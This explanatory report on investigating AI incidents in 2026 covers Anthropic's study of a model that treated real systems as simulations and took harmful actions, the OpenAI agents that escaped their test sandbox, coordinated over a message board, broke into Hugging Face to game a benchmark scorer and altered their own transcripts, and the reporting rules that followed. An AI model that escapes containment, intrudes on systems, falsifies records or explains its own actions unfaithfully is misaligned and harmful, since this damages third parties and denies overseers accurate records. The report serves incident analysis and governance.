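Anthropic also checked whether the model could recognise the evidence. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident, without the rest of the transcript, and they judged 79 percent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so in only three cases, about 1 percent of its actions. Part of this gap probably arises because the researchers asked the copies directly, while the original model did not have to address the question and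 did not do so 27 percent of the time. This does not explain the whole gap, because the original model described 72 percent of the results as belonging to a simulation.

The model's explanations of its own behavior were unreliable. It acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of its answers, but in 27 percent when the researchers told it the answer was a private note. When it admitted some chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56 percent of the time. It stopped or limited its actions only 7 percent of the time.

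Anthropic then looked for doubts that the model had not written down, using a tool that turns the model's internal activity into short descriptions. For 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, the tool produced a description suggesting that the environment was real. The company treats this as weak evidence because the tool sometimes produces false descriptions.

Reruns also made one episode look less reassuring. An internal research model had broken into another organisation's system and stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. When Anthropic reran the transcript from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of reruns, so the original outcome may have been lucky. Inserting a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real raised the figure to 100 percent. Inserting a neutral statement also raised it, to 14 percent,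 which shows that editing can itself change what a model does.

These experiments have other limits. The edited transcripts still contained the model's earlier actions, and a model tends to continue what it has been doing. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of reruns when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40 percent when the model had taken three turns since. Other AI models also simulated some tool results and graded most of the outcomes. Anthropic still says that it trusts the written reasoning and the answers to questions most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them, although that experience did not prevent the mistake in July.

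The company simulated the incidents to find out whether the behaviour was limited to a few transcripts. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary tests, because the AI model running the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour. A model that called its surroundings fake was also correct in these tests. In separate simulated coding tasks unrelated to hacking, Mythos 5 tried to get outside its test environment about 60 percent of the time. Fixing the network settings would have prevented the original intrusions, but it would not have removed this behaviour from the model.

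Anthropic searched its training records for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Mild forms of the reasoning appeared in 3.4 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes early in this stage and in 2.0 percent late in it. If the rewards had consistently encouraged the behaviour, it should have become more common. In about 0.025 percent of episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying that its surroundings were simulated, which was true during training.

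Anthropic did find in its records a decision that it now regrets. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first was trained on some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. The second was trained without them, and was also penalised for asking the user unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version more usable, and it did only slightly worse in alignment tests, so Anthropic released it. Because the two versions differed in more than one way, comparing them could not show how much the missing exercises mattered.

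A later experiment came closer to finding the cause. Anthropic took a version of the model saved halfway through reinforcement learning and trained a copy on a broader set of such exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, the copy's reasoning scored 2.8 on average, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. The company is now reasonably confident that leaving the exercises out was a mistake, and thinks it probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour. But training can reduce a behaviour even when its cause is unknown, and Anthropic still can't explain why the behaviour was so severe in Mythos 5.

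## What happens when a failure is spread across agents and organisations?

Suppose 500 online shops use the same refund agent, which makes 2,000 decisions a month for each of them. A fault in the model sends the money to the wrong customer in one decision out of 10,000. The agent makes a million decisions a month across all the shops, so about 100 refunds go to the wrong customer. But each shop has only one such case every five months on average.

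If the fault strikes at random, the share of shops that see exactly *k* cases in a month follows the Poisson distribution:

e^(−0.2) × 0.2^*k* / *k*!

| Cases a shop sees in a month | Number of shops | Cases at those shops |
|---|---|---|
| None | 409 | 0 |
| One | 82 | 82 |
| Two or more | 9 | 18 |
| Total | 500 | 100 |

A shop that sees a single case will probably treat it as a one-off mistake. The nine shops with two or more may not connect them either, and next month the repeats will mostly occur at different shops. If the developer asked shops to report only repeated cases, it would hear about roughly 18 of the 100 cases. It would do better to ask for every case, including those that look like accidents.

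Real failures are often less evenly spread. If the fault affected only the 50 shops that sell in two currencies, each would see two cases a month on average, and about 30 would see two or more. Those shops would be more likely to notice the fault, but only someone who compared them with the other 450 could find out what they had in common.

Pooling helps even more when the same harm already happens for other reasons. Suppose that one refund in 20,000 already went astray, and a new model version doubled the rate to one in 10,000. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, a single shop would need about 235 months of decisions from before the change and another 235 from after it. All 500 shops together would need about 14 days from before and 14 from after. Single hospitals had a similar problem when the number of sepsis alerts jumped early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

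### What pooling needs

The shops need shared identifiers to combine their cases. If half of them record the version of the refund agent and the other half record the name of the underlying model, a search for either will find about half the cases. Each refund also needs its own identifier, so that a case isn't counted twice when both the shop and the payment company report it.

Organisations also need common categories for failures. One shop might file a misdirected refund under payment errors, another under fraud and a third under customer complaints. Even a single company can change how it categorises an incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first understood its most serious incident of 2026 mainly as a security issue. It later concluded that the cause was misalignment, meaning that its models had pursued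 their tasks in ways their developers did not intend. A search for misalignment incidents in July could therefore have missed this one.

Finally, someone must be allowed to see the combined records. The shops compete and have promised their customers privacy, so they may not be willing or allowed to share transcripts. The developer is better placed, but it may have agreed to store nothing for some of its customers. Whoever manages the combined records also needs to know how many decisions each shop made, because a rise in cases could simply mean more shops had joined.

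A date, a model version, a category and a count of decisions would have been enough for the calculations above, so a pool can reveal a common fault without full transcripts. The transcripts become necessary once somebody notices the pattern and wants to explain it.

### Who holds which record

Evidence of even a single misdirected refund may be split among four parties. The split depends on contracts and settings, but a typical one might look like this.

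| Party | What it usually holds | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Model versions, training records, changes to its servers | Whether the refund was correct |
| Deployer (the shop) | Prompts, policies, orders, approvals | Changes inside the model, cases at other shops |
| Tool provider (the payment company) | The request it received, the credential behind it, the result | Why the agent made the request |
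| User (the customer) | What she asked for and what she received | Everything in between |

Each party can check its own records and find nothing wrong. When a refund goes wrong, for example, the payment company may have received a valid request, the shop's policy may have been up to date, and the developer's servers may have been running normally. To find the fault, an investigator has to follow the refund across all their records, which is much harder if the companies did not pass on the same trace identifier.

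In July 2026, OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face spent several days investigating the same incident without knowing it.

### Three signals at OpenAI

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the agents in separate test environments that were supposed to have no internet access, but all of them could reach Artifactory, a program OpenAI hosted to supply software packages. The agents found ways to use it to leave each other messages and reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face's systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 took part in the attack.

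People at OpenAI had noticed parts of this behaviour well before the break-in. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes three occasions.

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The report describes no response |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run and its message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
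| 5 July | After an outage of Artifactory, responders found an administrator account that nobody had authorised | OpenAI took the server offline, preserved its storage, rebuilt it and blocked the weakness the agents had used |

The report gives no reason for the decision on 27 June. One plausible explanation is that staff expected strange network activity from a test of hacking skills, so a real failure looked normal to them.

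The response on 5 July was much fuller, but it dealt mainly with a compromised server. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or why the agents' communication mattered. Yet the responders on 27 June had traced the activity to a message board, and the internal team had seen one in May. These findings had apparently not reached the people who decided when testing could resume.

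That mattered because the repairs did not stop the communication. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt server, and by that afternoon they were leaving messages on it. A responder who knew what the agents had used the old server for would have had reason to check whether the rebuilt one allowed the same use.

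Hindsight can easily make judgments about this too harsh. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them, while OpenAI concedes only that some signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Neither account mentions how many other alerts staff handled in those weeks, so a reader can't judge how much these stood out. But responders had already worked out where the June alert came from, so it was more than an unexplained signal.

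OpenAI also says that the monitor it now runs on its models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This may well be true, although the company expanded the monitor after studying the incident. A monitor had already alerted people two weeks before the break-in, and they let the test continue. An earlier alert helps only if the person who receives it understands it and has the authority to stop the test.

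### Two investigations of the same incident

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself, using a language model that sorts its security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system and described a log of more than 17,000 events. The company knew a great deal about what the agents had done, but not which model they ran on or who had started them.

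Even reading the log was difficult. Hugging Face first gave it to commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines, and rebuilt the timeline in hours instead of days.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. The two companies now had most of the evidence between them, but neither realised that their records belonged together.

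OpenAI discovered its part in the incident through a separate failure. On 19 July its monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity on OpenAI's systems, where agents had gained access they were not supposed to have. OpenAI says this activity did not contribute to the break-in at Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier. Without it, the company might have taken much longer to discover what had happened. Axios reports that the secrets the agents could read on OpenAI's systems included credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, so the tool itself may also have been at risk.

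While investigating the alert on 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's platform. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials, and Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them during its own incident response. Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes this as the moment OpenAI realised that both companies were dealing with the same incident.

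OpenAI's report is a little more careful, and treats the match as showing only that a shared incident was possible. This seems right, because some of the credentials the agents used had been exposed on the internet, where a different attacker could have found them. Coincidence became much less likely because Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside account that OpenAI had found.

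Hugging Face may have recorded a clue even earlier. Wijk and colleagues found that on 10 July, the day before the break-in, Hugging Face rejected some of the agents' requests as automated traffic because they came from an OpenAI server. But OpenAI was a legitimate customer, so traffic from its servers would not have looked suspicious by itself.

WTOP News' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) confirms that Hugging Face learned only that week that OpenAI was responsible, about nine days after the agents first obtained data from Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July did not list the server name or the outside account. If Hugging Face had those details by then, sharing them could have let OpenAI search its own logs four days sooner. Publishing such details can warn an attacker, but companies can exchange them privately. They can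 also compare hashes of stolen credentials without revealing the credentials.

### Correcting the account together

Once the companies had connected their investigations, they could correct each other's mistakes. OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's later report, according to Fortune (2026). In an update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said that by 29 July outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, were helping to check what the agents had done in both companies' networks.

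Some of the evidence was held outside both companies. The agents had also taken over a machine that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the internet. According to an excerpt from Hugging Face's report, reposted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, investigators recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions from the agent's logs on a code sandbox, a machine for running untrusted programs. Without those logs, Hugging Face would have had a much less detailed account of the attack on its own systems.

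The machine also caused a mistake about who was responsible for it, because a system's name in a log doesn't necessarily show who runs it. Its owner had labelled it CyberGym, the name of a well-known security benchmark. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face issued a correction on 30 July, clarifying that an unknown third party had deployed and labelled the machine and that ExploitGym's maintainers had played no part in OpenAI's tests.

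Hugging Face also corrected the reported length of the attack and its description of the affected datasets. The first notice had said that the assessment was incomplete, so these corrections don't show that it was careless. Waiting until every detail was certain would have delayed the warning to users to replace their credentials.

### Many agents behind one credential

Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one credential for Artifactory by design. OpenAI removed it from new workloads on 5 and 6 July because agents had misused it. The company's report does not discuss how sharing the credential affected the investigation, so what follows is inference. Server logs commonly identify the sender of a request by its credential. If thousands of agents share one, the log can show that some agent sent the request, but not which one, which test it was working on or which model it used. A responder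 on 27 June who wanted to stop only the misbehaving agents would have needed another way to identify them, such as the network address of each agent's environment.

Something similar probably happened at Hugging Face. The agents used real users' credentials, so the account records would have pointed to people who had nothing to do with the attack. But the credentials helped connect the companies' investigations, because both companies had a record of them. A credential can therefore be good evidence that two logs concern the same event without reliably identifying who acted.

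The messages contained names, but the agents had chosen them. Wijk and colleagues first thought that "PHASEONE", which appeared in many messages, was a stage of a joint project. They learned that it was an agent's name only on their third visit to OpenAI. They were unsure at first whether each name always belonged to the same agent. They became more confident after tracing messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them, though they still found occasional cases of mistaken identity.

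This tracing took far more work than reading a sender's identifier from a log would have, and it was possible only because OpenAI had kept the transcripts. An investigator with only the message board would have had thousands of messages from authors known by nicknames.

### What the outside investigators had

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation organisation METR and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety research group Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days on terms that let the company redact non-public information. Their two main sources were a copy of the message board and a collection of transcripts that grew with each visit. The copy had 1.2 million entries, mostly fragments of about 6,000 files, along with about 63,000 ordinary messages.

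| Visit in 2026 | Transcripts | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | 80, then about 285 | Little with confidence, because they did not know how complete the records were |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | How agents reasoned about the attack, but not how sophisticated their cooperation was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | How large joint projects developed, and that agents had altered some records |

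The 285 transcripts contained only about 30 percent of the relevant activity. OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion, and this search missed many agents that helped in other ways. The larger set came from a simpler search for any agent that used the main message board. If the investigators had published after their second visit, they would have missed the altered records.

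The investigators tested the final set of transcripts by choosing 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the exact action that had sent each one. They found 93 and concluded that the transcripts covered slightly over 90 percent of the board's activity. The margin of error for a sample of that size is roughly five percentage points. Because the sample came from the board, it can't measure communication elsewhere, although the investigators' other searches suggested there was relatively little. Some of the missing activity had disappeared when an agent's environment restarted, and some transcripts ended too early.

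The transcripts had approximate times for the start and end of each run but none for the actions in between. To put events in order, the investigators looked for moments when an agent happened to see the current time, then estimated the times of the actions between those moments. They tested this method by hiding known times and estimating them. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 90 percent were within about a minute, but the worst was off by nine hours.

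These errors are small for a timeline of several days, but they matter when many agents act at once. The agents sent over 70,000 messages and files in about five days, an average of nearly ten a minute. At that rate, an error of one minute could make a reply appear to come before the question. Recording the time of each action would have avoided most of this work.

### Altered records

The investigators found at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent, in which an agent had altered the record of some of its tool calls. Someone who read only the altered entries would be misled about what the agent had done. The alterations they found were small tests and easy to recognise. The true number is probably higher, because their search missed several cases they found by other means, and more careful alterations would be harder to detect.

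In the observed cases, the agents wrote in their reasoning that they made these alterations to fool an automated scorer, not people. They wrongly expected the scorer to check their transcripts for cheating. But a false entry misleads a human reader just as easily, whatever its purpose. A hash chain would not have exposed these entries, because they were false when first written.

Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI had given them, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's report that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The monitors may use a separate log, or OpenAI may have examined different attempts. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and neither document explains the difference. OpenAI could settle the matter by comparing the 96 transcripts with the logs its monitors received.

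The message board may also have had gaps. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained control of systems that would probably have let them delete messages. The investigators found several failed attempts to delete messages and none that succeeded, but they had no transcripts from 19 July, so they could not rule out a successful deletion.

The records still have value. The main events appear in many transcripts, in messages that other agents answered and in Hugging Face's own evidence, so a few false entries could hardly account for them. The alterations matter more for a claim that depends on a single transcript, such as the claim that one agent ran a particular command.

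### When AI has to read the evidence

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Two million tokens are roughly 1.5 million words, which would take a person about 100 hours to read. The investigators therefore left most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model, and spent about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI to run them. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, too many for the investigators to check in full.

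Some of the analysis was wrong. One analysis agent omitted a large amount of data from a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. When an agent in the incident submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description, the analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

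This is a particular problem when an investigation covers several agents, because the choice of analyst may affect the results. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol itself. The investigators found no case in which it had lied to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. A second model from a different developer could have repeated part of the analysis, and people could have checked the places where the two disagreed. This would have reduced the risk but not removed it, because two models can make the same mistake.

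Wijk and colleagues believe that a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that the investigation would have been impossible in the available time without AI. Their counts of messages and files are probably more reliable than their descriptions of individual agents, because they could check the counts with ordinary software.

### What the agents were looking for

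The organisations that examined the incident explained the agents' motive somewhat differently. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the agent inferred that the site might hold the benchmark's reference solutions and broke in to cheat the test. OpenAI also says the agents were looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues agree that the agents were cheating, but think they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked.

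The evidence comes from the messages and the agents' reasoning. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce the answers, but they did not submit them because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained each one. OpenAI's setup had no such check. An investigator with only Hugging Face's logs could have seen which files the agents took but would have had trouble discovering this mistaken belief.

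The right fix depends on what the agents were trying to do. If they were trying to get the answers, moving the reference solutions to a safer place might prevent a similar attack. If they were trying to fool a scorer because their tasks were impossible, that would help less, and the developer should look for broken tasks. OpenAI's figures support the second possibility. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22 percent) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some of them may be very hard rather than impossible, but an agent would still have had a reason to look for a way around solving them.

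Records of what agents did can also draw attention away from what people did. In a WTOP News article, Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected to describing the incident as AI acting on its own, because people had decided to switch off specific safeguards. The transcripts cannot show why people made that choice, or why on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June. Emails, meeting notes and interviews might show why, but OpenAI's response was outside the scope of the METR and Redwood investigation.

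## Do incident reports and outside investigations lead to corrections?

OpenAI and Hugging Face worked out what had happened in July 2026 by voluntarily comparing their evidence, and OpenAI gave outside researchers access on terms it had negotiated with them. Legislators and regulators have begun to replace such arrangements with requirements to keep records and report incidents. These requirements help only if they cover the important failures and someone checks that the developer has fixed the fault.

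### Europe's rules on records and reports

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 11 requires the developer to write technical documentation before such a system goes on sale and to keep it up to date. Article 18 requires the developer to keep that documentation available to the authorities for ten years after the system goes on sale. Article 12 requires the system to be able to log events automatically throughout its life. The developer (Article 19) and the deployer (Article 26) must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. Authorities can demand to see the documentation and the logs if they give a reason. Article 72 also requires the developer to collect and analyse data on how the system performs after it goes on sale, roughly as the Mayo Clinic team did in its twice-weekly checks.

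Six months is much longer than the seven days that Cloudflare's paid plan stores traces. In 2026, one of Anthropic's failures took 72 days to notice. If that were the average, the formula for the online shop's traces implies that a log kept for seven days would still exist when the failure was noticed in about 9 percent of cases, and a log kept for six months in about 92 percent. The Act is vaguer about what the log must contain. Article 12 lists specific contents only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. A hospital could keep its logs for six months and still have no record of which laboratory codes its software had ignored.

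Article 73 requires developers to report serious incidents to the national authority. These are deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The developer must report an incident as soon as it finds a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report can be incomplete. The developer must then investigate, and must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause.

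These rules work better for obvious accidents than for silent failures. If a sepsis model misses slightly more patients each month, there is no single incident to report, and it may be impossible to tell which patients a better model would have helped.

The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by their use, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Article 55, which covers the largest general-purpose models, has applied since August 2025. It requires developers of those models to record serious incidents and possible corrections and report them to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".

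### American states, and the Hugging Face case

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models (those trained with more than 10^26 calculations) to report "critical safety incidents". Three of the four kinds of incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but it counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

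California officials said that the Hugging Face incident did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by the AI governance think tank GovAI. About 700 agents had helped break into another company, but nobody had been hurt. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but GovAI points out that EU rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

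| Rule | Who reports | How soon | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Developers of high-risk systems | 15 days, or 10 or 2 for the gravest cases | National authority |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the largest general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | AI Office |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services |
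| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (a federal bill) | Developers of models that the government designates | 7 days | Secretary of Commerce |

The federal bill would cover some events that California's law leaves out. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* lists attempts to evade human oversight or resist shutdown as reportable incidents, even if no one is harmed. In the most serious cases, the Department of Commerce would have to notify congressional leaders within 48 hours.

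Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* explains that the auditors check whether a company follows its own safety framework, not whether the framework is adequate. A company with an undemanding framework could therefore pass easily.

In September 2026 there was still no general federal duty to disclose dangerous behaviour by an AI model, according to CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* Publicly listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Anthropic filed for a listing only in October, so this rule did not cover its incidents that summer.

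### What the October guidance asks developers to keep

On 16 October 2026, the US standards institute NIST, the intelligence agency NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten practices for handling incidents while training or testing advanced AI agents. The practices are voluntary, and the document gives no authority the power to demand records. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a lawyer's summary in National Law Review, nevertheless predicts that they will become a benchmark for judging whether a developer behaved reasonably.

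Several of the practices would have helped the METR and Redwood researchers who studied the Hugging Face break-in. Developers should keep time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs that are sufficient to reconstruct what each agent did, and agents should have no access to them. Those researchers had to estimate when most actions happened. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check the analysis. In the OpenAI investigation, the model that did most of the analysis had also powered some of the attackers.

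The agencies also ask developers to keep model weights, training checkpoints, test environments and rejected tool calls. Rejected calls are easy to overlook because they have no effect, but they show what an agent tried before it found a way that worked.

NIST plans to update its manuals on incident response and log management for AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The log management update may cover where data came from and what evidence investigators need.

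### One event, three classifications

The US agencies define a "control incident" as an incident in which agents take significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator set. A "control near miss" is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) applies this definition to a case that Anthropic disclosed in October. During a test, a model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy did not load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. Anthropic's models filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way between May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised.

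Hoefer thinks the visa applications look a lot like a control incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines incidents as events that caused harm or could have. The applications were probably a near miss by that definition, and they almost certainly weren't an incident under SB 53. Incident counts from two sources are therefore comparable only if both use the same definition.

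The federal definition also treats an action as instructed if an attacker caused it, for instance by hiding a command in a web page. This separates attacks from actions that nobody instructed, but developers may not know which occurred until they finish the diagnosis. Waiting to classify an event before reporting it could delay the report by weeks.

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, objects that the practices are written for developers, although about half of the incidents that four large developers disclosed between July and October reached an outside party. The objection is only partly fair, because the practices include notifying affected organisations and sharing timelines and transcripts with them. But they give those organisations little guidance on what to record themselves.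 Those organisations' own logs are valuable because the agent did not write them, and an organisation that deletes its logs after a month can't use them to check a developer's account of an incident that happened several months earlier.

### A federal duty without a procedure

The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump set up on 4 October 2026, took a firmer line than the agencies. (The administration calls AI "super intelligence".) After the visa case, it told developers that reporting and remedying incidents was a national security duty, not a voluntary step. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that no details were given on how the government would monitor compliance or what sanctions it might impose. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes the task force's warning that "a failure to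 take responsibility will not be tolerated", but the warning did not settle either point.

*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force adopted its charter in mid-October and put the defence official Emil Michael in charge of designing a reporting process. On 17 October its head, Jay Clayton, was still describing mandatory reporting as under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*. Within about ten days, then, the task force had called reporting both a duty and an option. It was most likely stating an expectation first and looking for a legal basis afterwards. The task force has 120 days to make its recommendations, so they are due in February 2027.

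At a meeting on 12 November, Michael reported progress on national standards for developers' incident reports (CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*). On 3 December, six companies that had signed a voluntary accord with the White House agreed that by 31 December 2026 each would form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). Each also aims to have a committee of independent board members review its compliance by 31 January 2027.

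### How incidents have come to light

Formal reporting has played little part in revealing the incidents of 2026. According to GovAI, the public learned of them through independent research, announcements by the developers and by the companies their agents had broken into, and government evaluators. Developers disclosed some incidents only after independent researchers had discovered them, according to CNA's November article.

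Nobody knows what share of incidents has become public. The TechRadar article counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, and puts the true number of documented cases at over 80. That tally comes from one person, who works for a company that sells security services. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had earlier documented 44 incidents for a report published in May 2026. They included escapes from test environments, invented results and attempts to cover up what an agent had done. Four developers had given METR access to their best internal models and to extensive unpublished information, so outsiders could not have compiled the same list from news articles.

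Public databases depend mostly on such articles. The AI Incident Database had collected 1,140 incidents by 2025, while a largely automated tracker run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, was adding about 330 reports a month (Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*). The difference in pace reflects how the two collect reports more than how often AI fails. Neither would contain an event like the Mayo Clinic's missing troponin results unless somebody had published an account.

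Researchers can still use these databases to learn what kinds of failure occur. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) cites an analysis of 169 incidents reported in the media between 1988 and 2021, 95 percent of which did not involve an attacker. Security teams that prepare only for attacks would be unprepared for most of these incidents.

The United States had no central government database of AI incidents at the end of 2025, though several research groups were calling for one (Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025)). Turri (2026), in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, recommends making reports to such a database mandatory so that the government would get first-hand accounts it could investigate. She also suggests an anonymous reporting channel for engineers and a register of AI systems set up before anything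 goes wrong. If two hospitals reported trouble with differently named products, the register could show that both contained the same model.

Listed American companies mentioned AI in 7,856 filings about significant events between November 2022 and September 2025, but nearly all concerned commercial matters such as contracts and financial results, and safety rarely came up. Some companies may have had nothing to disclose, and others may have decided that a failure did not matter to investors. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, propose that the US financial regulator define which AI incidents are material to investors. Their examples include systematic model failures and errors that a company must correct for many customers. This would remove one excuse for not disclosing failures, but investors may not care about a failure that harms only outsiders.

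### Seventy-two days before the clock starts

On 18 July 2026 one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic did not notice for 72 days, according to TechRadar, and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay.

Legal deadlines generally run from the moment a developer learns of an incident. If Anthropic told the police ten days after noticing the tip, the whole delay was

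72 + 10 = 82 days.

The report would have met a 15-day limit. A 72-hour limit would have shortened the total delay by less than a tenth, to 75 days, while detecting the tip in half the time would have saved 36 days. A strict deadline can even give a company a reason to search less thoroughly, because the deadline applies only to what it finds. Requiring companies to search transcripts regularly would reduce the delay more in cases like this one.

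Australia waited about as long. OpenAI notified it 84 days after AI agents breached the portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, among other systems, according to the same article. Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. The right correction depends on how much of each delay came before the company found the breach and how much came after. OpenAI needs better monitoring if it found the Medicare breach late, but if it found the breach early and spent weeks deciding what to tell Australia, it needs a rule about who makes that decision and by when.

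In the meantime, the affected organisation can do nothing to protect itself and may be deleting evidence. If Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, had kept its access logs for only 60 days, it would have deleted the relevant entries before OpenAI's message arrived.

### Whose terms?

Air accident investigators have legal powers and are independent of the companies they examine, whereas the METR and Redwood researchers went to OpenAI by invitation. According to The Indian Express, they could read the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices, and their inquiry covered only one week of a two-month episode, the week of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from what they published.

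The limit on the period seems to have mattered most. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, told the newspaper that the agents' later takeover of OpenAI's infrastructure was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was remedying it. OpenAI's own report covers the full two months, but in less depth, so readers have only the company's account of the takeover.

The researchers also had little time. OpenAI first invited them for only two days, and they did not learn how the agents had organised themselves until the last day of their third visit. OpenAI deserves credit for asking them back, but the researchers could not have insisted on it, and another company might have let the inquiry end after two days.

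The researchers also wrote in a footnote that their work depends on fostering "strong working relationships with companies". Nothing suggests that they softened their findings, which were embarrassing for OpenAI. But an organisation that needs to be invited back has a reason to soften its findings, and readers can't tell from a published report whether it did.

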